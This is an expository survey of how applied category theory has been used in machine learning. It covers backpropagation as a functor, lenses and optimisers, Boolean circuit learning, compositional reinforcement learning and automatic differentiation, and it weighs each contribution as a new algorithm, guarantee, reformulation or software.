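# What applied category theory has contributed to machine learning

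## Categories, functors and string diagrams, and how to judge a contribution

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies composition, including how functions chain together, how processes run in sequence or in parallel, and what is preserved when one system of processes is translated into another. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane published the first general account in 1945, for use in topology, and the theory has since become a common language across much of pure mathematics. Applied category theory uses the same tools to study databases, quantum circuits, chemistry and, since about 2017, machine learning. Neural networks are a natural candidate because each is a long composite of simple functions, but the benefit of describing them in categorical terms is less clear.

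The work has spread widely. Shiebler, Gavranović and Wilson (2021), in *Category Theory in Machine Learning*, divided it into gradient-based learning, probability, and the study of symmetry in learning algorithms. They found these areas largely disconnected and noted that hardly anyone had studied whether the generalised learning procedures converge. Jia, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning*, added a fourth area, which uses toposes (categories with enough structure to have their own internal logic). Crescenzi (2024), in *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, planned to survey the whole field but decided it had grown too large, and instead described four separate strands within deep learning.

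### The machine learning in brief

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input x and a list of parameters p and returns an output f(p, x). For example, a model that sorts images of 28 by 28 pixels into two classes takes a list of 784 numbers as x and returns one number between 0 and 1, which the user reads as a probability. A neural network is a model that chains several layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed, usually non-linear function called the activation. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

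Training means searching for good parameters. The designer picks a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on example data. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces the parameters p with p − α∇L(p), where L is the loss and α is a small positive number.

The loss comes at the end of the chain and most of the parameters come earlier, so the procedure depends on the chain rule. The notation g∘f means "first f, then g". The Jacobian of a differentiable function at a point is the matrix of all its partial derivatives there. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of g∘f at w equals the Jacobian of g at f(w) multiplied by the Jacobian of f at w. For example, if f(w) = 3w and g(u) = u², then at w = 2 the slope of f is 3, the slope of g at u = 6 is 12, and the slope of the composite is 36.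 The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) treats the rule as the basis of all derivative computation. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network, evaluates this product from the loss backward.

Another idea from machine learning that comes up constantly is equivariance. Suppose a model labels every pixel of a photograph with the object it belongs to. If someone rotates the photograph by 45 degrees, the map of labels should rotate by 45 degrees too. *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, pictures this as two paths, one that applies the network and then rotates, and one that rotates and then applies the network. A model is equivariant to rotation if both paths always give the same result. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, are approximately equivariant to shifts of the image.

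### Four definitions

A category consists of objects and arrows (or morphisms) between them. Two arrows can be chained when the first ends where the second begins. Chaining is associative, so (h∘g)∘f = h∘(g∘f), and every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is chained with unchanged. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) use a category they call NN, whose objects are the spaces ℝⁿ of lists of n numbers and whose arrows are all functions between them. So far, this only describes which layers fit together. For example, a layer that turns three numbers into two is an arrow from ℝ³ to ℝ², so the next layer has to start at ℝ².

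A functor is a map from one category to another. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it preserves identities and composition, so F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f). Differentiation is an example. In the first category, the objects are the spaces ℝⁿ, each with one marked point, and the arrows are the differentiable functions that send marked point to marked point. In the second, the objects are dimensions and the arrows are matrices, composed by multiplication. The functor sends each space to its dimension and each function to its Jacobian at the marked point, and the equation for composition is exactly the chain rule. *Unraveling the iterative CHAD* (2025), a paper on computing the derivatives of programs, has a version in which derivatives run backwards, as they do in backpropagation. Its proof that this version is a functor is a single sentence appealing to the chain rule.

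If F and H are functors between the same two categories, a natural transformation from F to H supplies an arrow η_A from F(A) to H(A) for every object A. For every arrow f from A to B, these arrows must satisfy H(f)∘η_A = η_B∘F(f), so both paths from F(A) to H(B) give the same result. Equivariance is a special case of this condition.

For example, the pixels in a ring of three can be shifted by zero, one or two places. These shifts are the arrows of a category with a single object. A functor from this category into vector spaces assigns the object a space, here ℝ³, and specifies how the shifts act on it. A natural transformation from this functor to itself is a single linear map L from ℝ³ to itself that gives the same result whether the shift comes before or after it. One such map adds to each pixel its right-hand neighbour. It turns (1, 2, 5) into (3, 7, 6), and a shift one place to the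 right then gives (6, 3, 7). Shifting first gives (5, 1, 2), which L also turns into (6, 3, 7). *Unnatural Algorithms in Machine Learning* (2023) contains the general argument for groups, which are collections of reversible transformations such as rotations. *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the group with a more general category and constructs network layers that are natural transformations there too.

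A monoidal category also has a way to place objects and arrows side by side. In NN, placing ℝⁿ beside ℝᵐ gives ℝⁿ⁺ᵐ, and two functions placed side by side each act on their own part of the input. An example is a network that processes an image and its caption in separate branches before joining them. The two kinds of composition must be compatible, so running both first layers and then both second layers gives the same function as composing the layers within each branch and then placing the branches side by side.

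### A two-layer network as a diagram

String diagrams are drawings of arrows in a monoidal category. Wires stand for objects and boxes for arrows. In the diagram of a small two-layer network, read from bottom to top, two wires, x₁ and x₂, enter at the bottom, and each splits at a dot that stands for copying. One copy of each wire goes into box a₁ on the left and the other into box a₂ on the right. These two boxes are the first layer. Each has one output wire, and both output wires enter a third box, b, which is the second layer. A single wire, y, leaves the top of b.

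The drawing has no numbers in it and computes nothing yet. It is an arrow in a category of pure syntax, which contains every diagram that one can build from these wires and boxes. A functor from that category to NN provides the meaning. Let it send every wire to ℝ, every copying dot to actual copying, and the boxes to these functions:

- a₁ becomes max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- a₂ becomes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
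- b becomes u − 2v, where u and v are the outputs of a₁ and a₂

The functor law determines the rest, because the meaning of the whole diagram must be the composite of the meanings of its parts. When each input is 0 or 1, the network computes "exclusive or", returning 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If b instead returns v alone, the diagram is unchanged but the network computes "and". These are two functors on the same syntax, and training amounts to a search among such functors.

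*An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) states the general fact behind the example, which is that choosing a meaning for each basic box determines the entire functor. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018), a textbook by Brendan Fong and David Spivak, uses this fact to give a method for working with signal flow diagrams. One cuts a large diagram into small pieces, writes down the simple matrix for each piece, and combines the matrices by multiplying them or setting them side by side.

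Tull and colleagues define a compositional model, which consists of the basic wires and boxes with any equations between them, a category of meanings, and a functor from the first to the second. They trace the definition to William Lawvere's 1963 work on logic. NN is one choice for the category of meanings. If wires become finite sets and boxes become tables of conditional probabilities, the same kind of diagram describes a probabilistic model. Tull and colleagues use the same kind of diagram for decision trees, linear models, recurrent networks, transformers and causal models.

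Such a broad definition tells us little about any one thing it covers. Tull and colleagues regard the string diagram of an ordinary neural network as essentially equivalent to the computational graph that engineers already draw, with formal rules for reasoning added. They also grant that the diagram does not make the network understandable, since individual neurons may mean nothing to an outsider. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, writing that any model can be framed compositionally but that doing so helps only with a specific goal in view. These concessions are more convincing because both groups advocate the method.

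### How to judge a contribution

In October 2025 a master's student posted *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?* (Pierre R, 2025) on the category theory community's Zulip chat server. The only category theory professor in his department had asked him whether people in AI use category theory just as a succinct language, or whether its theorems are essential to some non-trivial result that would otherwise be impossible or much harder to prove. Restating things in terms of functors would not count. She compared this with the study of Hopf algebras, an algebraic structure, where he recalled her saying that classification theorems do need category theory.

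Ryan Wisnesky answered that category theory applies to any compositional system, just as group theory applies to any symmetric one, but that people often don't need to use it, simply because they are clever. He pointed out that database theorists spent years working out which logic programming languages are closed under composition without thinking of it as category theory. James Deikun doubted the premise, because hardly any theoretical results of any kind apply to AI as people practise it, and engineers proceed by experiment. He wrote that there are therefore probably no important results that essentially use category theory, but that this is very weak evidence about whether there could be. The mathematician John Baez finds that applied category theory is often useful less for its theorems than for software, and that the theorems often merely show that the software makes sense.

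Nobody in the thread named a theorem that met the professor's standard, though the last reply suggested looking through the slides of that year's applied category theory conference. Six messages over three days cannot settle the matter. Deikun's point does change what one should expect, however: if theory in general has had little grip on practice, an empty list for category theory is no special failing. It is no recommendation either. And Baez's answer suggests that "essential theorem or mere language" is too coarse a choice. Four verdicts do better:

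- New algorithm: a procedure or architecture that did not exist before the categorical work.
- Guarantee: a proved statement about how a method behaves that nobody had before.
- Reformulation: a restatement of a known method or result in categorical terms, with no new procedure or guarantee.
- Notation or software: a way of writing models down, or a program library, that people can use whether or not there is a new theorem behind it.

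One piece of work can make several of these kinds of contribution. The account of the chain rule as a functor is a reformulation. *To Describe or Construct Statistical Learning Models Using the Category-theoretical Language* (2026) is a minimal case of notation. Category theory there is "merely used as a language", and a category is just a family of objects. The paper omits the arrows, which it calls the real thrust of the subject, and so leaves nothing to compose.

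The verdicts do not measure success. A new algorithm can perform worse than an old one, and a library built on well-known mathematics can save its users months of work. Evidence of success therefore has to match the verdict. An algorithm needs comparisons with rival methods, a guarantee needs realistic assumptions, and software needs actual users.

The professor's real concern is whether category theory was needed. The counterfactual test is whether someone could have reached the same result as easily without it, or in fact did. A toy case is the problem of finding all linear layers on the ring of three pixels that are equivariant to shifts. Each linear layer is a 3 by 3 matrix M. In the categorical approach, we set up the one-object category and the functor, look for all natural transformations, and unpack the definition into the equation MS = SM, where S is the matrix that shifts by one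 place. Solving it shows that each row of M must be the row above moved one place to the right, so three numbers determine all nine entries. This is the weight sharing of a convolutional network, and the derivation proves that no other linear layer is equivariant to shifts.

The direct derivation starts by requiring that shifting the input shifts the output. This requirement is MS = SM, and from there the two derivations are the same. The guarantee is real, but deriving it doesn't require category theory. Likewise, Shiebler and colleagues observe that many researchers on equivariant networks derive the properties explicitly, without defining categories and functors. The problem is harder when the symmetries differ from one input to the next, as they do for graphs, because a single group no longer describes them all.

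The two halves of the test differ in strength, because the record can show that somebody did get the result by other means, while the claim that somebody could have is a guess. Hindsight makes that guess easy, since a short proof often looks inevitable once a longer way of thinking has led to it. The test includes the words "as easily" because, as Wisnesky's remark about human cleverness suggests, almost nothing would pass if a result had to be strictly impossible without category theory. The record is enough for the chain rule, which Leibniz was using in 1676.

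## Backpropagation as a functor and learners as lenses

Besides differentiation, a training step needs a target for the output, a measure of error and a rule for changing the parameters. Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, set out to describe the whole step compositionally. They asked whether a learning algorithm for functions from A to B could be chained with one for functions from B to C to give one for functions from A to C.

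A learning algorithm from A to B can't be directly composed with one from B to C. The training data for the combined algorithm are pairs (a, c) of an input and its target output. The second algorithm can train on the first's output together with c, but the first has only the input a and no target in B. Fong and colleagues add a function that produces the missing target.

### The four parts of a learner

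A learner from A to B consists of:

- a set P of parameters
- an implementation function I(p, a), which returns an output in B
- an update function U(p, a, b), which takes an input a and a target b and returns new parameters
- a request function r(p, a, b), which returns an element of A to serve as the target for whatever comes before

A learner (P, I, U, r) from A to B composes with a learner (Q, J, V, s) from B to C. The composite has a parameter pair (p, q) and computes J(q, I(p, a)). For a training pair (a, c), let b = I(p, a) be the intermediate value and b′ = s(q, b, c) the second learner's request. The new parameters are U(p, a, b′) and V(q, b, c), so the target c affects p only through b′. The composite's own request is r(p, a, b′).

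With this rule, learners are the arrows of a category called Learn, whose objects are sets. Strictly, an arrow is a learner up to relabelling of its parameters, because ((p, q), n) and (p, (q, n)) are different tuples. The identity learner has no parameters, returns its input unchanged and passes any target back. Learners can also run in parallel, so Learn is a monoidal category.

The definition does not require a learner to improve with training. It allows an update function that always returns the old parameters, and Fong and colleagues acknowledge that they do not require learners to converge.

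### Gradient descent as a functor

Gradient descent gives a large family of learners once a step size ε and an error function e(x, y) are fixed, where e compares one output number x with its target y. The total error E is the sum of e over all the output numbers, and the update function takes the usual gradient step from p to p − ε∇ₚE.

The request function computes a target b′ for the earlier layer. Suppose the error at the end of the network changes at rate g as the intermediate value b changes. The earlier layer receives only b′, not g, and computes its own error e(b, b′). Its update is right only if the slope of e(b, b′) with respect to b equals g, so the request function solves ∂e/∂x(b, b′) = g for b′. If b is a list of numbers, it solves the equation for each number separately.

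Fong and colleagues prove that gradient descent with any fixed positive step size is a monoidal functor to Learn from Para, the category of differentiable parametrised functions between the spaces ℝⁿ. The error function e must be differentiable. For each fixed x₀, the function sending y to ∂e/∂x(x₀, y) must also be invertible on the real numbers, so that every slope corresponds to exactly one target.

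This means that one can chain the layers into a network and then derive gradient descent for the whole, or derive gradient descent for each layer and then chain the learners, and get the same learner either way. Because the functor is monoidal, this also works when one splits the network into parallel branches. The proof applies the chain rule. The theorem doesn't require the error to decrease, so it holds even if the step size is so large that training diverges.

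Squared error, e(x, y) = ½(x − y)², meets the condition. Its slope is x − y, so the request is b − g. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no classification, does not quite meet it, because its slope, (x − y)/(x(1 − x)), is undefined when x is 0 or 1. Fong and colleagues note that in practice the outputs stay strictly between 0 and 1, where requests do exist, but their theorem does not formally cover this case. Absolute error, |x − y|, is further from meeting the condition, because its slope is only ever 1 or −1, so no target could produce a slope of 3.

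A small example shows the mechanism. Take two scalar layers, b = pa and c = qb, with squared error, a = 1, p = 2, q = 3, target 5 and step size 0.1. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight w, with target y, the formulas reduce to

U(w, x, y) = w − εx(wx − y) and r(w, x, y) = x − w(wx − y).

1. Running forward gives b = 2 and c = 6.
2. The second layer trains on input 2 and target 5, so q becomes 3 − 0.1 × 2 × (6 − 5) = 2.8.
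3. Its request to the first layer is 2 − 3 × (6 − 5) = −1.
4. The first layer trains on input 1 and target −1, so p becomes 2 − 0.1 × 1 × (2 + 1) = 1.7.

Ordinary backpropagation differentiates the whole error ½(qpa − 5)². The derivatives are 3 with respect to p and 2 with respect to q, so a step size of 0.1 again gives p = 1.7 and q = 2.8. The network now returns 4.76 instead of 6.

Fong and colleagues interpret a request as a corrected input, one that would have reduced the error. The request of −1 would have increased it, since feeding −1 into the second layer gives −3, which is further from 5 than 6 was. The request overshoots because its formula contains no step size. It is still the right message because subtracting it from the actual input gives 2 − (−1) = 3, the slope that the first layer needs.

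*Neural Nets via Forward State Transformation and Backward Loss Transformation* (Jacobs and Sprunger, 2018) passes back a whole loss function instead of a target. In the example, the second layer turns the loss ½(c − 5)² on its output into the loss ½(3b − 5)² on its input, and the slope of this new loss at b = 2 is 3. Nothing needs inverting, and backpropagation is again functorial. The invertibility condition therefore comes from encoding slopes as targets. It is little help in judging which losses work with backpropagation, and people routinely train networks with cross-entropy, for example.

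By the standards set out earlier, the theorem is therefore a reformulation. It uses the existing update rule, and Fong and colleagues say that the idea of training each unit on data derived from the whole is "to some extent" well known. Their lasting contribution was a definition for others to build on. De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) still call the work seminal in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*.

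### Para, lenses and reverse derivatives

*Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) splits the learner into three separate constructions, for parameters, two-way information flow and differentiation, and builds the training step from them.

To handle parameters, the Para construction turns any monoidal category C into a category Para(C) with the same objects. An arrow from A to B in Para(C) is a parameter object P together with an arrow of C from P ⊗ A to B, where ⊗ means "placed side by side". Chaining two arrows places their parameter objects side by side. The two scalar layers thus become one arrow that has two parameters and computes qpa.

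The parameters can also pass through another arrow first, which Cruttwell and colleagues call a reparametrisation. For example, the copying map w ↦ (w, w) gives both layers the same weight, so the network computes w²a. This is an example of weight sharing, which convolutional networks also use.

Lenses handle the two-way flow. The idea comes from programming and databases, where the forward part of a lens reads a value out of a record and the backward part writes a changed value back in. A lens from (A, A′) to (B, B′) consists of a forward map f from A to B and a backward map f* from A × B′ to A′. Here A and B hold values, while A′ and B′ hold feedback. The backward map receives the original input as well as the feedback. To chain (f, f*) with (g, g*), one runs f and then g going forward, and turns feedback c′ into

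f*(a, g*(f(a), c′))

going backward. Request functions compose in just this way. Fong and colleagues had already noticed that lenses are learners without parameters, and that learners in turn are a special case of open games, a compositional model of interacting players in economics.

What remains is to get the backward map from the forward one. Robin Cockett and six co-authors defined reverse derivative categories in 2019, and Cruttwell and colleagues rely on their definition. In such a category one can add arrows, and every arrow f from A to B has a reverse derivative R[f] from A × B to A, subject to seven axioms. For smooth functions, R[f](x, v) is the transposed Jacobian of f at x, multiplied by v. One of the axioms is the chain rule in its backward form:

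R[g∘f](x, v) = R[f](x, R[g](f(x), v)).

This is the rule for composing lenses, so sending f to the pair (f, R[f]) is a functor from the category to its category of lenses. The invertibility condition is no longer needed because the feedback is now a gradient instead of a target.

*Functorial String Diagrams for Reverse-Mode Automatic Differentiation* (2021) notes that reverse derivative categories do not naturally accommodate higher-order functions, which take other functions as inputs. Programmers use these constantly, so differentiating whole programs requires other tools.

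### Optimisers, losses and learning rates as lenses

A network paired with its reverse derivative still cannot train. It takes feedback on its output and returns a suggested change to its parameters, but a training step should take a labelled example and return the new parameters. Cruttwell and colleagues add three more lenses to make a complete training step.

The loss is an arrow of Para whose parameter is the correct answer. Squared error, softmax cross-entropy (the standard loss for choosing among several classes) and other losses can be written in this form. The learning rate is a lens that ends the diagram on the right. It takes the value of the loss and returns the feedback that starts the backward pass. In ordinary training this feedback is the constant −ε. The optimiser is a reparametrisation on the parameter wire, and for plain gradient descent it adds the suggested change to the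 old parameters.

In the worked example, the learning rate supplies −0.1, which the loss multiplies by 6 − 5 to get −0.1. The second layer multiplies this by b = 2 to get a change of −0.2 for q, and by q = 3 to get feedback of −0.3 for b. The first layer multiplies that feedback by a = 1 to get a change of −0.3 for p. Adding the changes gives q = 2.8 and p = 1.7, as before.

Better optimisers store information about earlier steps, so their lenses include a state as well as the parameters. In the table, p′ is the suggested change, ε is a fixed step size and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

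| Optimiser | State | Parameters passed to the network | New parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | none | p | p + p′ |
| Momentum | previous change s | p | p + s′, where s′ = γs + p′ |
| Nesterov momentum | previous change s | p + γs | p + s′, where s′ = γs + p′ |
| Adagrad | running total g of squared changes | p | p + εp′/(δ + √g′), where g′ = g + p′² |
| Adam | running averages m of changes and v of squared changes | p | p + εm/(δ + √v), with m and v updated and corrected for their start at zero |

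Nesterov momentum is the best argument for using lenses here, because it is the only one of the five optimisers with a non-trivial forward map. It evaluates the gradient where the parameters are about to be. After the first step of the example, the previous changes are −0.3 and −0.2, so with γ = 0.5 the forward map gives the network 1.55 and 2.7 instead of 1.7 and 2.8. Programmers usually handle this lookahead as a special case, but in the lens framework it is part of the forward map, which every optimiser already has.

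The framework checks that the parts fit together, but not that they work. For example, Cruttwell and colleagues misprint the momentum rule as s′ = −γs + p′, which is still a valid lens. Since p′ already points downhill, the minus sign makes each step partly undo the previous one, which is the opposite of momentum.

Wiring the same parts differently gives other procedures. If the optimiser is on the input wire, training changes the image and leaves the network unchanged. This is deep dreaming, which can make a landscape look more like whatever the network classifies as a cat. Cruttwell and colleagues thought softmax cross-entropy was the more natural loss for deep dreaming, but found no published example that used it. They also suggested combining deep dreaming with any of the optimisers above, but reported no tests of either idea.

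Everything in the table predates their work, so this too is a reformulation, though a much broader one than Fong and colleagues'. They also wrote a proof-of-concept Python library that builds a layer by chaining three lenses and obtains the derivative from the chaining. On MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, a model built with the library reached accuracy comparable to the same model in Keras, a mainstream framework. This is evidence that the library is correct, but it doesn't show any advantage over Keras. Para has stayed in use longer, since a 2024 position paper made it the starting point for a general theory of network architectures.

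### Learning Boolean circuits

New algorithms are most likely to come from outside the smooth functions, because the axioms for reverse derivatives don't depend on real numbers. *Reverse Derivative Ascent* (Wilson and Zanasi, 2021) uses these axioms to train Boolean circuits, which process bits. Circuits are efficient to run, but existing methods such as BinaryConnect and LUTNet train with real numbers and only extract a circuit afterwards, so Wilson and Zanasi wanted to train the circuit directly.

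A circuit built from XOR and AND gates describes a polynomial in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with XOR as addition and AND as multiplication. The usual definition of a derivative does not apply here because a bit cannot change by a small amount, but polynomials can still be differentiated by the usual symbolic rules. With these derivatives, polynomials over the bits form a reverse derivative category. A training step XORs the prediction with the correct label to get the error, sends the error through the reverse derivative, and XORs the result into the parameters.

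Two Boolean circuits that compute the same function can have different derivatives. For bits, x AND x equals x, so a circuit that computes "x AND x" does the same thing as a plain wire. As polynomials, the first is x², whose derivative is 2x = 0 modulo 2, and the second is x, whose derivative is 1. To deal with this, Wilson and Zanasi call a circuit safe if no AND gate receives both of its inputs from the same original input, and they prove that every circuit has a safe equivalent. But chaining two safe circuits can produce an unsafe one. They acknowledge that Boolean circuits therefore do not form a reverse derivative category, so their motivating example falls slightly outside the theory.

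They ran experiments on two datasets, Iris and MNIST. Iris contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. They rounded each measurement to a single bit and reached 98.0% accuracy on two of the species and 73.3% on all three. For MNIST, they reduced each pixel to a bit, used only the digits 0 and 1, and reached 99.2% accuracy.

These percentages are weaker evidence about the algorithm than they appear. The Iris model is a lookup table with one entry for each of the 16 possible bit patterns. If the current entry is t and the correct label is y, the error is t + y. Adding the error to the entry gives t + t + y, which equals y because t + t = 0. Training therefore overwrites each entry with the label of the latest flower that had that pattern, a simple procedure that doesn't require derivatives.

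The MNIST model learns a mask of 784 bits that should resemble an average 0, and answers "1" when an image overlaps too little with the mask. Wilson and Zanasi trained it with a brute-force method, which flips each bit in turn and checks whether the output changes. They did not use the compositional derivative because their prototype could not yet convert circuits into safe ones. The definition behind the brute-force method comes from a 2012 paper on Boolean derivatives by Martín del Rey and colleagues, and someone who knew that paper could plausibly have written down the same training rule. The categorical approach's contribution is efficiency. For a lookup table on n input bits, brute force needs a number of evaluations exponential in n, while the compositional derivative is a circuit only a constant factor larger than the original.

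Reverse derivative ascent is still new, and there is little evidence that it is useful. Wilson and Zanasi acknowledge that a new method would normally have to show results on all ten digits, that nobody yet knows how to design good circuits for this one, and that they have no guarantee it converges. A follow-up listed in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* extends the approach to polynomial circuits.

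### catgrad

In *CATGRAD*, Wilson (2024) also turned the theory into a compiler. It represents a model as a string diagram and uses a functor to map the diagram to optics, a generalisation of lenses. This produces a single diagram for one complete training step, which the compiler turns into ordinary code. Mainstream frameworks usually work out derivatives while the program runs, but catgrad includes the derivative in the compiled code, so training can run without catgrad or any other deep learning framework installed.

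The catgrad project is active but small. It began in Python, but the original repository now directs users to a Rust version maintained by the company Hellas.AI. Wilson published the first Rust release in May 2025, according to Rust Digger's *catgrad* page. As of January 2026, the Python repository had 207 stars and seven forks on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *catgrad* entry.

The Rust version can check that the shapes of a model's arrays match, draw the model and run it. Catgrad 0.2.0 can use two Rust libraries, candle and ndarray, as optional back ends. The documentation for catgrad 0.2.1 still advertises compiled forward and backward passes, and lists a serverless runtime as "coming soon". Its top-level modules include a type checker, an interpreter and compiler passes, but none devoted to differentiation, so it is hard to judge how complete its support for training is. The project's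 documentation does not prominently feature speed comparisons with PyTorch or JAX, which would be the natural evidence for a compiler.

### Compositional reinforcement learning

Fong and colleagues asked how to chain learning algorithms so that the whole trains correctly. A related question arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. If a robot learns separately to reach for a block and to lift it, is doing one after the other the best way to do both? *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu, *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) develops a theory of such combinations.

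The standard model of a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving to other states after each action, and rewards. Bakirtzis and colleagues make these processes the objects of a category. An arrow maps the states and actions of one process to those of another while preserving probabilities and rewards. They prove that this category has pushouts, which glue two objects together along a shared part. For the robot, the reaching and lifting tasks share the states in which the hand is already at the block. Gluing the two tasks along those states gives one larger task. Bakirtzis and colleagues call a chain of such gluings a zig-zag diagram.

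The theory does guarantee that if the robot learns an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each sub-task separately, following these policies in turn is optimal for the whole task, under two conditions. First, once the robot has completed a sub-task, no available action may undo it. Second, the best action for the current sub-task must also be best when the rest of the chain is taken into account. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Bakirtzis, Savvas and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem and calls the second condition a strong assumption. It fails, for instance, when a robot on a grid has to visit two places equally far from its starting point, since the better one to visit first may depend on what comes later. The guarantee is modest because this condition comes close to assuming the conclusion.

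The theory also covers safety rules. *Categorical semantics of compositional reinforcement learning* (Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu, 2022, preprint) removes forbidden states from a process, along with every action that has any chance of leading to them. Removing every joint state in which two robots occupy the same place, for example, keeps them from colliding. An agent in the reduced process cannot break the rule. This works only if the transition probabilities are known. The construction is simple enough to state without categories.

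In the experiments reported in the 2024 companion paper, Bakirtzis and colleagues simulated a robot arm on four tasks: lifting a block, stacking two blocks, fitting a nut over a peg and moving a can to a bin. They trained a separate agent for each sub-task and compared these agents with a single agent trained on the whole task, using five random seeds for each setting. On block lifting, the separate agents reached a 100% success rate after about 150,000 training steps, while the single agent took about 225,000. On stacking, the separate agents' success rate passed 90%, while the single agent's stayed below 50%.

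It's unclear how much of this gain comes from category theory. Bakirtzis and colleagues chose the sub-tasks by hand and gave each agent only the information and movements it needed. The lifting agent, for example, receives only three numbers and can only move up or down and work the gripper. These choices make learning easier whether or not they are described in categorical terms. The obvious comparison is with other methods that split tasks into parts, such as MAXQ, which Thomas Dietterich published in 2000. Bakirtzis and colleagues cite this work but leave the comparison to future research because, they say, there is no fair benchmark.

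They also tested whether the robot could reuse its reaching and lifting skills when learning to stack. Training became much faster, but the final success rate was lower than when every part trained from scratch, because the hand sometimes got stuck on the second block.

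## Automatic differentiation derived from categorical laws

Lenses and reverse derivatives suit a fixed chain of smooth functions, but training code also contains loops, lists, trees, and functions that take other functions as arguments. Automatic differentiation turns the code for a function into code for its derivative by applying the chain rule throughout. Its forward mode computes how a small change in the inputs changes the outputs, so getting the full Jacobian of a function with m inputs takes m passes. Its reverse mode works back from the outputs and needs one pass for each of them. Training uses reverse mode because a loss has one output and often millions of inputs.

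### Why correctness is not obvious

Calculus does not define derivatives for many programs. For example, a program may take a function g and return the function that applies g twice. It is unclear what the derivative with respect to g would be. Lucatelli Nunes (2026), in *Freely generated categorical structures and automatic differentiation*, proves that smooth manifolds, the usual spaces of calculus, cannot accommodate such inputs. A smooth function on the real line can take any values at n chosen points, so a space of all such functions would need at least n dimensions for every n, but a manifold has only finitely many. Other problems come from data types whose values can be either pairs or triples of numbers, which have no single dimension, and from loops that never end, which have no result to differentiate.

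Automatic differentiation can give a wrong derivative even for a program with simple branching. The program "if x = 0 then return 0, else return x" returns x for every input, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. A tool that differentiates only the branch taken will return a derivative of 0 at x = 0, because that branch is a constant.

According to *CHAD* (Vákár and Smeding, 2021), implementations for richer languages usually handle this complexity by running the program, recording the basic operations it performs, and differentiating the resulting list. Recording slows the program down and gives the compiler less opportunity to optimise the derivative code. The alternative is to transform the source code before it runs, but most reverse-mode transformations of this kind relied on overwriting memory or jumping around in the program, so it was unclear whether they were correct.

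### Solving for the derivative

Elliott (2018), in *The Simple Essence of Automatic Differentiation*, begins with the laws that differentiation should satisfy and calculates the algorithm from them. He treats the derivative of f at a point a as a linear map, written Df(a), which sends a small change in the input to the approximate change in the output. In this notation the chain rule for g∘f reads Dg(f(a))∘Df(a), which uses the value f(a) as well as the two derivatives, so Elliott keeps values and derivatives together:

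D⁺f(a) = (f(a), Df(a)).

He then requires D⁺ to be a functor from ordinary functions to a new category, whose arrows return a value together with a linear map. Composition in this category is not yet defined, so he uses the chain rule to solve for it in the functor law, D⁺(g∘f) = D⁺g∘D⁺f. To compose two arrows, one runs the first at a to get (b, f′), runs the second at b to get (c, g′), and returns (c, g′∘f′). Associativity needs no separate proof, because it carries over from ordinary functions through the functor law.

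Elliott finds the rules for parallel composition, copying and arithmetic in the same way. Linear operations, such as copying and addition, are their own derivatives. The derivative of multiplication at (a, b) sends (da, db) to b·da + a·db. A compiler plugin translates ordinary code in Haskell, a functional programming language, into these building blocks, so the programmer does not have to write in categorical form.

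The rules work for any representation of linear maps that supports the same operations. To get reverse mode, Elliott represents each linear map from A to B by its transpose, which goes from B to A. Transposing reverses the order of composition, swaps copying with adding, and swaps selecting one component of a pair with building a pair from one component and a zero.

The function f(x, y) = (x + y)x copies the pair (x, y), adds the two numbers in one copy, selects x from the other, and multiplies the results. The table shows the computation at x = 2 and y = 3. The forward pass runs from top to bottom, and the backward pass from bottom to top, starting with a gradient of 1.

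| Operation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the pair | (2, 3) becomes (2, 3) and (2, 3) | (2, 2) + (5, 0) = (7, 2) |
| Add one copy, select x from the other | 2 + 3 = 5, and x = 2 | 2 becomes (2, 2), and 5 becomes (5, 0) |
| Multiply | 5 × 2 = 10 | 1 becomes 2 and 5 |

The value is 10 and the gradient is (7, 2), which agrees with the partial derivatives 2x + y and x. x affects the result both through the sum and directly, so its gradient is 2 + 5. The addition at the top of the backward column is the transpose of the copying at the top of the forward column. Forward mode would need two passes, one for a change in x, which gives 7, and one for a change in y, which gives 2.

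Specialists already knew all of this. Elliott quotes a 2008 paper by Barak Pearlmutter and Jeffrey Siskind that describes how copying turns into addition, and he traces backpropagation to Seppo Linnainmaa's work in 1970. Elliott contributed a short derivation of a reverse mode that neither records a list of operations nor overwrites memory. Shiebler and colleagues add that the derivation specifies exactly which computations the forward and backward passes share. Crescenzi notes that Elliott's pairs behave much like lenses.

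Elliott's algorithm appeared efficient to him, but he left a detailed performance analysis to future work. The method also covered only programs that work on tuples of real numbers and don't take functions as arguments.

### CHAD and the gradient of a function

Vákár and Smeding extended Elliott's method to functions as arguments. They call the result Combinatory Homomorphic Automatic Differentiation, or CHAD, where "homomorphic" means structure-preserving.

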